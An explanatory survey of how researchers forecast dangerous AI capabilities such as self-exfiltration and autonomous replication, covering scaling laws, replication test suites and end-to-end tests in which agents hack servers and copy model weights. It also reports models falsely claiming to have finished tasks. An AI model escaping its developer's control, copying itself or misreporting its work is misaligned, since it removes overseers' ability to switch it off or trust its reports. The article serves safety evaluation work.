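# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities such as self-exfiltration: scaling laws, capability tests and their limits

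## Self-exfiltration, capability tests and scaling laws: the basic ideas

Capability forecasting is the part of AI safety research that tries to predict, before an AI model exists, what it will be able to do. Developers and outside evaluators test current models for a skill, see how the results change from smaller models to larger ones, and project the trend forward. Much of the work concerns skills that could do serious harm, such as self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to a machine that its developer does not control. If the copy kept running, the outcome could be what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

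### Models, weights and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Practically all current language models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights, numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The largest models have billions and possibly trillions of weights, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Weights are ordinary data, so anyone who has them, software to run them and enough hardware has a working copy of the model.

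A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to a second program, called scaffolding, and the combination is a language-model agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents built at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was formerly called ARC Evals. The scaffolding sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action, perhaps a terminal command. The scaffolding runs the command on a virtual machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole history back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck.

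A test therefore measures the whole agent, not just the model's weights. The same model might do much more with better scaffolding or some more training, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a given model.

### Self-exfiltration, self-replication and ARA

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the key question about the risk from misaligned models is whether a model could steal its own weights and copy them to an outside server. Leike considers a model to be under its developer's control if the developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. As a rule of thumb, this means the model runs on the developer's own servers. If it runs on somebody else's, the developer has to ask the owner for help, and the owner may be slow or unwilling. Copies are also so easy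 to make that nobody could be sure of having found them all. The developer can stop a model under its control from doing further harm by switching it off once someone notices, but loses that option if the model exfiltrates itself.

Leike listed three ways a model could exfiltrate itself: persuading an employee to release its weights, tricking an employee into releasing them, or exploiting a security hole in the servers. All three depend on the defenders as well as the model, which makes forecasting harder. The ability a model needs to escape rises when the developer improves its security and falls when more staff get access to the weights. Leike therefore wanted developers to test a model's persuasion on their real engineers and its bug-finding on their real systems.

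Self-replication means that a model gets a copy of itself running on another machine, whether or not the developer allows it. A model can do this without self-exfiltration if the developer has published the weights, because it then has no security to defeat. It can also self-exfiltrate without replicating, if it uploads its weights to outside storage but cannot get them running there.

Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is a larger bundle. Kinniment and colleagues call a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

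- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Leike concluded that ARA skills matter only once a model is already out. He expected them to be easier than self-exfiltration, because many more people can do such tasks than could get the weights out of an AI lab.

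The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) groups several abilities under "self-proliferation": breaking out of the local environment, evading monitoring, earning revenue, running large numbers of other AI systems and exfiltrating weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that Anthropic's definition of ARA also includes exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving humans. A report that a model "can replicate" therefore needs to be checked for whether the model had to overcome any obstacles.

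### Ability and tendency

Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed that developers test their models for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it has a propensity to do so. Their cautious rule for combining the two is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals.

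People who run capability tests try to keep a model's unwillingness from affecting the result. GPT-4 and Claude, the models inside METR's 2023 agents, often refused unethical tasks. When they did, the human overseer replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one in which the model agreed to make a plan, then let it continue. In a run where the agent was supposed to obtain a student's login details with a fraudulent email (the student had consented), the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Such a run is good evidence of what the agent can do under pressure, but almost no evidence of what it would do unprompted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that completing a task once doesn't establish how reliably the system would succeed, or whether its deployment would allow the harmful consequences.

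One reason to concentrate on ability is that it is easier to measure than alignment. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, because they must give assurance across a very wide range of settings, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only for the test. Another reason is that a model unable to exfiltrate itself will not do so whatever its motives, whereas good behaviour in tests does not rule it out. Leike accepted that a model able to exfiltrate itself might not choose to, but pointed out that the developer would then have to prove that it would not seriously try. However, even a good forecast of ability does not give the probability that a model will escape.

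### Why developers want the warning before training ends

By the time a finished model is tested, its weights are already on the developer's servers and employees may be using it, and stronger security takes time to install. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed starting before a large training run. The developer would test models from earlier runs and small experimental models to try to forecast the planned model's results, then repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. If a result was worrying, the developer could study the cause, change the data or the method, train a smaller model instead, or delay or pause the run.

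A reassuring result on today's model does not guarantee the same result on the next one. Kinniment and colleagues judged their agents to be far from capable of ARA, but they declined to say the same of the next generation unless someone tested those models part-way through training. They imagined that generation as having 100 times the effective compute (a term explained below). Leike hoped that developers could "draw scaling laws" for dangerous capabilities and predict how future models would score before training them. This hope rests on the fact that one property of language models does follow such a law.

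### The scaling law for training loss

That property is the loss. For each token in a text, the model assigns probabilities to all the tokens that might come next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the one that did. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain and correct every time. As developers spend more computation on training, the loss falls along a curve of this form:

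L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

- C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. For a language model it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- L(C) is the loss that the model reaches with that compute.
- E is the irreducible loss. Most sentences can go on in more than one way, so even a perfect model would often be unsure of the next word. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the loss of the best possible predictor, which depends on the text alone and which no amount of scaling lowers.
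- a sets the size of the part that more compute can remove.
- b, a positive number, sets how fast that part shrinks.

The curve describes only well-chosen runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for instance, keeps just the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fits the law to those runs.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports E = 1.52, a = 1590 and b = 1/6 for a family of language models called Farseer. With 10^21 operations, C^(1/6) is about 3,162, so the removable part of the loss is 1590/3162 = 0.50 and the total is 2.02. With ten times as much compute, C^(1/6) rises to about 4,642, the removable part falls by 32% to 0.34, and the predicted total falls by 8% to 1.86. The prediction for 10^22 operations is a short extrapolation, because the largest run in the fit used about 10^21.6, or two-fifths as many.

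Leaving out E can seriously distort a forecast. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the same curve's values at 10^20 and 10^21 operations extrapolates to a loss of 1.45 at 10^24, whereas the curve gives 1.68. A loss of 1.45 is impossible because it is below the floor of 1.52. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows the effect on real data from six Pythia models, where omitting the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

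Researchers disagree about what determines b. Liu and Gore argue that general features of current architectures fix it. In their account, loss falls with the cube root of model size and of the amount of training text. The best use of compute increases each as the square root of C, so loss falls with the sixth root of C. Data and design would then change only the coefficients. They make this case in a position paper, and the more common view is that the exponent depends on statistical patterns in the training text and so could change with the text. Estimates of the exponents are also somewhat fragile. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted 240 data points behind a widely used law from Hoffmann and colleagues, which has separate terms for model size and training text. It got 0.37 for the exponent on text, compared with 0.28 in the original.

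Even so, OpenAI used a curve of this form to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of code that was not in the training data. It fitted the curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was highly accurate.

### Effective compute

Raw compute is a poor basis for comparing models from different years, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. One way to calculate it is to use an older recipe's scaling law to find how much compute that recipe would need to match the new model's loss. Suppose a new training recipe reached a loss of 1.86 with 10^21 operations, where the Farseer curve needs 10^22. Measured against the older recipe, the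 new model's effective compute is 10^22 operations, ten times what it actually used. The hundredfold increase that worried Kinniment and colleagues could therefore come from ten times the computation and a recipe ten times as efficient.

The adjustment depends on the reference recipe and on the text used to measure loss. If that text is ordinary prose, the adjustment would underestimate the benefit of a recipe that greatly improved a model's programming, one of the skills needed for replication, but barely improved its prediction of prose.

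### From compute to ability in the real world

To forecast whether a model could self-exfiltrate before training it, a developer has to infer the model's loss from its planned training compute, its test scores from its loss, and what it could do outside the test from its scores.

The inference from compute to loss has the best record of the three. It fails when the large run uses a different training recipe from the small ones, or when the small ones were badly tuned. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compared several sets of runs and found that the fitted curve predicted further results only where the researchers had tuned the training settings. Small errors also matter. On the Farseer curve at 10^22 operations, a loss 1% worse than predicted is what the curve predicts for a run with 27% less compute.

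Predicting a test score from loss is harder. Loss is an average over a lot of text, while a test may depend on a few difficult steps, so the score can stay near zero while the loss steadily falls, then rise abruptly (a pattern called emergence). Shevlane and colleagues named this as a limit of their proposal. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also treats the lowest loss a model can reach on a given test set as dependent on its training data, so models with equal training loss may perform differently on the test.

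A high test score doesn't show real-world ability when the test leaves out obstacles that a real attempt would meet, or when the model scores well for some other reason, such as having seen the answers in training. For example, Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents working account credentials for most tasks, although the agents often failed at creating accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, noted that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and judged that systems of the time could not do this.

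Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 on how well their findings would carry over to real deployment, and gave none a high mark. They had two studies on autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions, and they rated the evidence "Speculative". They also doubt that anyone could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties, so part of this gap in the evidence may be permanent.

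## Testing the separate skills that replication requires

A model would have to complete many steps to replicate outside a laboratory, and failing at one of them would often be enough to stop it. A test of the whole sequence therefore gives little warning, because a model that can do everything except pay for a server scores zero, the same as a model that can do nothing. Several groups of evaluators have instead divided replication into parts and tested each part in a closed environment. This lets them see progress earlier, but it is hard to infer from the separate results whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

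### The suites of 2023 and 2024

Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks for the METR agents described above. The easiest was to search a file system for a password. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-source language model on a rented server, and writing a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. They meant all twelve to be easier than ARA. They reasoned that an agent that could survive in messy real conditions could do most or all of these tasks, so an agent that fails most of them is not capable of ARA. Passing all twelve would not show that an agent is capable of ARA, because it might still be unable to keep itself running for a week.

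Four agents attempted each of the 12 tasks once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

How the agents failed is more informative than how many tasks they failed. They could usually propose a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they did not recover when something went wrong. More than half of one agent's failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop. In the restart task, an agent built on Claude wrongly guessed where the program it had to restart was stored, then tested its script by trying to kill the running program. The agent would have switched itself off if METR had put the real program on that machine instead of a dummy.

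These results were a poor basis for a forecast, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged. They knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs improve continuously with scale, and they thought a small change to the scaffolding or the training might remove a fault such as looping. A possible example was GPT-4, whose released version completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, apparently because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and less harmful, though not to be better at replication.

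Google adopted the approach for its own models. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes testing agents on difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and self-improvement. Google did not find the agents close to succeeding on most of them. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind then developed the method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), under the heading of self-proliferation. Their main addition was to divide each task into milestones, so that evaluators could see how far an agent was from finishing a task it never completed. For setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the milestones were downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address. If an agent could not manage the download, the evaluators could do it for the agent and see whether it could manage the rest.

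### RepliBench

The most thorough suite of this kind is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published in April 2025. The designers adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works backwards through everything the outcome requires. They started from autonomous replication and kept dividing until each branch ended in something they could test. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, group the results into four domains:

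- **Obtaining weights.** The agent must copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of various strengths, such as encryption.
- **Obtaining resources.** The agent must get money or computing power. One task is to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message verification. Another is to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity check that financial firms make on new clients, by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated ID.
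- **Replicating onto compute.** In the most demanding task here, the agent must set up copies of itself across a network of machines, each serving a set of weights and running an agent script, and a copy must then be able to do the same.
- **Persistence.** The agent must keep its access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control. One task is to build a system for commanding a network of machines to a fixed specification.

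The suite has 86 tasks in 20 families. (AISI's summary page gives 201 families, evidently a misprint.) All the tasks run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and where possible the designers replaced outside services such as payment processors with simulations.

Black and colleagues report results for five models using pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest variants alone.

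This measure is lenient. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@10 is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is 6.7%. The 50% threshold therefore doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds once in fourteen attempts from one that never fails. That is appropriate for skills an agent can safely retry, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, but less so for copying weights out of a guarded server, where a failed first attempt may set off an alarm and prevent a second.

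Models did well on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. They could also write self-propagating programs and exfiltrate weights past simple security. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, they still could not pass the KYC check, get past more realistic defences around the weights, or set up a robust, lasting deployment from scratch. On the KYC task, models often tried to draw an identity card with a basic image-editing library, and the results were unconvincing.

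AISI expected later models to perform substantially better on the KYC task because better image generators had come out since the tests. It based this forecast on what the models had lacked when they failed, not on a scaling curve. Dividing replication into separate skills makes this kind of reasoning possible, and the reasoning may be as useful as the scores.

### How the scores have risen

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks how models from different dates perform on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

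These figures are not directly comparable with the April 2025 results because they cover about half of the suite and are average success rates over ten repeats of each task, not pass@10 scores. A model that succeeded in 60% of independent attempts at a task would have a pass@10 of 99.99% for that task.

The rise is too large to be explained by measurement problems, but it is hard to turn into a date, because a percentage cannot keep rising at this rate for long and a score of 100% corresponds to no particular level of danger. AISI states that its report "should not be read as a forecast". It also did not name the models, and it acknowledges some biases. Its testers often could not fine-tune the models, used less computing power per attempt than they could have, and did not always build custom scaffolding, so the scores may understate what the models could do. For some older models, they tested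 a later version than the one first released, which would make improvement look slower than it was. The newest results are from the third quarter of 2025, so the trend does not include the models of 2026.

The breakdown by domain is more useful than the average. In that quarter, the top five models were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but still struggled to replicate onto the machines and keep access to them. AISI notes in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model with a perfect score might still be unable to replicate, and might never try to.

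### Multiplying the parts

Suppose replication takes ten steps, the agent gets one try at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of completing all ten is then the success rate per step raised to the tenth power. An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps completes all ten 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes them 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time.

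Small improvements at each step therefore produce a large jump in success on the whole task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this can make an ability appear to emerge suddenly when the underlying error rate has been falling steadily. It also shows why evaluators test the steps separately. An agent that succeeds at 50% of steps completes the whole task about once in a thousand runs, and one that succeeds at 60% completes it six times in a thousand. Ten runs of the whole task will almost certainly show no successes for either agent, while ten or twenty tries at each step would reveal a good part of the difference. An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps can already complete the whole task sometimes, yet ten runs would still show no success about a third of the time.

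By the same arithmetic, an average success rate across domains can be misleading. An agent with a 70% success rate in each of four domains gets through all four 24% of the time. An agent with 90% in three domains and 10% in the fourth has the same average but gets through all four only 7% of the time. AISI found that models were strong in the early stages and weak in the later ones, which resembles the second agent more than the first. The average could rise entirely because of gains in domains where the models were already good, which would hardly change their chance of getting through all four.

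Other ways of combining the parts also have problems. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five small tasks, such as leaving a hidden process running or copying the agent's code into a neighbouring container (a sealed-off environment on the same network). The models passed in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Each model's overall score is the geometric mean of its task scores, which behaves like a product, and the task scores reward speed, stealth and economy as well as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore scored 7.58 out of 100 despite passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. Someone who saw only these scores would wrongly conclude that Claude could do more. The suite also leaves out obtaining money and computing power, and the agent has to copy only its code or a program file, not the weights of a large model,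 so even passing every task is weak evidence about replication.

### Retries, recovery and shared causes

The number ten was arbitrary, and the assumptions behind the multiplication matter more. In a real attempt, the agent could often retry a failed step. Suppose it gets two independent tries at each step and a failed try does no damage. The chance of passing each step then rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 66%. This is a bigger gain than halving the failure rate per step would give.

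Failures at different steps may also have a common cause. An agent might misunderstand its situation in one run out of five and then fail every step, but make no mistakes in the other four runs. A tester who measured each of the ten steps in fresh runs would find an 80% success rate for each and multiply these to get 11% for the whole task, but the agent would complete it in 80% of runs. Retrying a failed step within the same run would not help, because the agent would fail again for the same reason.

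| Success rate per step | Ten steps, one independent try each | Ten steps, two independent tries each | Ten steps, all failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% | 95% |

Other dependencies make the product too high. Evaluators who test a step in isolation usually start the agent from a correctly prepared state, but in a real attempt the agent has to continue from its own earlier work, including any mistakes. In METR's phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and personalised the email for that person. It might still have done well on a separate test of email-writing that supplied the correct research. METR's agents also forgot to pass account credentials to the sub-agents that needed them, and a test of one sub-task would never expose this error.

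The loops show that retries cannot be assumed to be independent either. An agent that repeats the same failing command twenty times has in effect tried once. Retries help only an agent that notices it has failed and does something different, so recovery is a skill in itself.

How much retrying helps depends further on what a failure destroys. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked this out for a chain of k steps, each with a small success probability p, and a budget of B attempts at single steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is approximately

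B × p^k

If the agent keeps all the progress it has made, the chance is approximately

(B × p)^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Take four steps, a success rate of one in a thousand at each, and 100 attempts. The first formula gives one chance in ten billion and the second about four in a million, roughly 40,000 times as much. The agent and its test scores are the same in both cases. Only the consequences of failure differ, and these depend on the environment: on whether, say, a cloud account survives a failed installation.

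They apply this to what they call a clean sheet, a test record without a single success. Suppose an agent has failed all ten tries at each of four steps. If each failure sends it back to the start, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 failures support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. An escaped model with a rented server and a few weeks could make far more than 10.

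Even these figures hold only under two conditions, which the tests don't check. The first is that the agent can't skip a step or take another route. The second is that its chance of success at a step never exceeds the rate in the test at any point in a real campaign, whatever it has learned by then. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a hidden common cause like the one above to show that it isn't enough for the second condition to hold on average. A model that learns from its mistakes is unlikely to meet that condition.

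### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Phuong and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that an agent would complete a task, even one it never completed in testing. Running the task many times and counting successes gives an unbiased estimate, but if the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it will need about 10,000 runs to succeed once, and each run may take hours. Phuong and colleagues proposed two alternatives, which Højmark and colleagues tested against counting successes.

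The milestone method estimates the success rate at each milestone, starting from a state in which the earlier ones are complete, and multiplies:

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2, given M1) × … × P(Mn, given Mn−1)

Testing milestones separately can make the estimate considerably more precise. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so that it completes the task once in 400 runs. A hundred full runs would most likely produce no successes. A hundred tries at each milestone would produce about five successes on each, giving the evaluator a reasonable estimate of 1 in 400 for the whole task. The variance of this estimate is roughly a tenth of the variance from full runs, and the testing takes a similar amount of work if each milestone is about half of the task.

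Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each part depended on the result of the one before, which should have suited the method well. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and involved running code in a terminal and solving logic and mathematics questions. The researchers ran each task in full 100 times and tried each milestone 100 times, using GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 for some of the easier tasks. The method worked when they counted a full run as a success only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The true success rate then lay within the 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the true rate lay outside the interval on seven of the ten, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

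This happened because agents found other ways to the answer. The milestones describe only one path, and the method doesn't count the others. For example, a person debugging a large program can fix the faults in almost any order, so a fixed sequence would leave out most successful attempts. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to get worse as tasks become more complex. More testing won't remove it, because the confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong list of milestones.

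The size of the error in Højmark and colleagues' ten tasks may not carry over to replication, because none of the tasks was dangerous and the models are old. They also started the later milestones from states that the agent had reached by itself, whereas Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person. A tidy human solution could make the next milestone easier than it would be in practice and so raise the estimate. That would offset some of the bias, but the two errors may not cancel.

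For milestones that an agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N possible actions, which the evaluators sort by the probability that the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that looks like progress. If it is number i on the list, the method charges the model log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which amounts to giving the step a success probability of

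1 / (i(i + 1))

That is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the values for all the steps.

The method scores a step at one half even when the model's first choice is right. A task of ten trivial steps, which the agent would complete nearly every time, therefore gets an estimated success rate of 1/1024. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the true rates. The method can still be used where nobody can define milestones, and it lets an expert steer the model into behaviour that it would rarely show unaided. But a bad estimate of a rare danger can be worse than no estimate, and these underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

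Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing from the statistics of rare events, which engineers have long used to estimate the chance of failures too infrequent to observe. In importance sampling, for example, the tester makes the event artificially common and then corrects for having done so. The correction factor is the true probability of each action divided by its probability under the artificial procedure. The expert method gets this factor wrong. Calculating it properly would require knowing how likely the expert was to choose each action, which is hard to know.

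### What scores on the parts can establish

AISI claims that a model that cannot perform all of the RepliBench tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, based on the institute's account of what replication requires. Developers can use this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every task could replicate.

Failing a task is stronger evidence about a model's ability to replicate than passing one, but only if replication requires that task, which depends on the circumstances. If a model's weights are already published, it doesn't need to exfiltrate them, so failing at exfiltration doesn't show that it can't replicate. A human accomplice could also pass the know-your-customer (KYC) check for a model. Black and colleagues write that the capability to replicate could soon emerge with improvements in the remaining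 areas or with human assistance.

A model can fail a test even if it has the skill being tested. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and quietly leave out parts that seemed ethically dubious. The score counts each of these as a failure. Even when a model is trying, a few failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. If it fails all ten independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper limit at 97.5% confidence).

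A suite like this therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve. When models failed nearly every task, many independent results supported the argument that they couldn't replicate, so a mistake about any one task hardly mattered. By summer 2025 the argument depended mostly on the tasks that tested persistence, robust deployment and extracting weights behind realistic defences. A forecaster would do better to track those few tasks than the average score, and to give models many more than ten attempts at each.

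Only a test of the whole sequence can show whether an agent would stay on task throughout, and whether it would recover from its mistakes or carry them into later steps. AISI lists end-to-end tests in realistic security environments among its next steps, but warns that the complexity of real systems makes such tests hard to build. Others have run end-to-end tests in simpler settings. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask models to deploy a complete working copy of themselves on another machine while under repeated threat of termination.

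## Tests in which models copy themselves, and the dates projected from them

In an end-to-end test, an agent gets one instruction and passes only if a working copy of a model is running on a second machine at the end. Teams at Fudan University, Palisade Research and Anthropic have reported passes, and Anthropic has also projected a date by which small models might pass. A pass means less if the testers did more of the work beforehand.

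### Fudan: copying to a machine the testers supplied

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves without human help. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. The team then widened the test to 32 models, all with published weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, from March 2025, reports that 11 of the 32 copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, a Mistral Large model and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5 14B, which fits on a decent home computer, succeeded three times.

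A trial counted as a success if the model and its scaffolding were both running on the second machine and the copy answered a greeting. Without instructions, the agent had to log in, move its files across, install the necessary software and start both programs. The Fudan team deliberately left some packages off the list of required software, so the agent had to work out what was missing.

The agent started with most of the things a real replicator would struggle to get. Its prompt contained the address of a login service and valid credentials. Logging in created a new container on the same physical server, with its own GPU (the kind of processor that large models usually run on). The agent's folder held its weights, its code and a script for launching the model. It didn't have to get past any security or pay for anything, and nobody tried to stop it before the time limit, which was 40 minutes,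 or two hours for the larger models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested models with better general scores than those the Fudan team used, and found that the models could do few replication tasks. The Fudan team inferred that those tests had failed to draw out the models' full ability. That may be right, since the team's scaffolding made the agent list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. But the team's task may also have been easier. Someone would have to run the same model on both sets of tasks to separate the two explanations, and the team complained that the companies had not published enough about their scaffolding and tasks to settle the matter.

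The team also reported a threshold average score of 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, below which no model replicated even once. Ten trials per model aren't enough to locate a threshold very well, since some of the 21 models that scored zero may have been able to replicate, but too rarely to succeed in ten tries.

### Palisade: breaking into the second machine

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, tested whether agents could hack a server and copy a model to it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the name of a server that ran a website with a security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the server, copy a model and its scaffolding there and start the copy. The run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

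This test was run on three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took control of the server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copy | 4 | 26 | 34 |
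| Copy answered | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

The samples are small, but the rise from 6% to 81% is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. None of the improvement came from the break-in, because Opus 4 already succeeded at that step every time.

The final success rates of Opus 4.6's two predecessors, 6% and 16%, would have been a poor basis for forecasting its own. A straight line through them gives about 22% for February 2026. The earlier stages of the test were a better guide. Opus 4.5 had started the copy in 70% of its runs but then usually failed to get an answer from it, so a successor that fixed only this fault could have reached 70%. The final scores of OpenAI's models gave less warning. GPT-5.1 failed all 85 of its runs, and GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 12 of 36.

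However, neither Claude nor GPT copied itself in these runs. Their developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an API, which passes requests to the model over the internet. The agents could not access their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. The 81% is the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed a different model on a weakly defended server. It does not measure whether Opus 4.6 could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

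The 81% can't be applied to later copies either, because Opus leaves behind a Qwen model and the next copy depends on Qwen's skill. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each new copy had a single try, a chain of copies would get through all three targets about once in a thousand attempts.

The open-weight runs are the real evidence of self-replication, because in them the models copied their own weights. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs on a single GPU. Air and colleagues also started it once on a rented machine in Canada, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, each with a different flaw. At a success rate of 33%, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The completed chain shows that this is possible,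 but a single run can't establish how often it would work.

A simple formula shows what such rates would mean for spread. Suppose each copy attacks one new server per round and succeeds with probability p, while defenders remove a fraction d of the existing copies. After n rounds, one copy has on average become

(1 + p − d)^n

With p at 33% and no removals, ten rounds produce about 17 copies. With p at 6%, they produce fewer than two, and the population shrinks if defenders remove more than 6% of copies per round. These figures are upper limits because the formula assumes every copy always has new targets as weak as Palisade's, each with a GPU large enough for the model.

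### Anthropic: spreading across household devices

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They wanted to know whether a model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, without large GPUs. They conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to do this.

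They tested three parts of the process:

- **Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware.** Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these ranged from small Nvidia boards and Macs to server processors.
- **Running a model on cheap devices.** Fifteen Android television boxes, at about $55 each, together ran the 26-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at 0.39 tokens per second.
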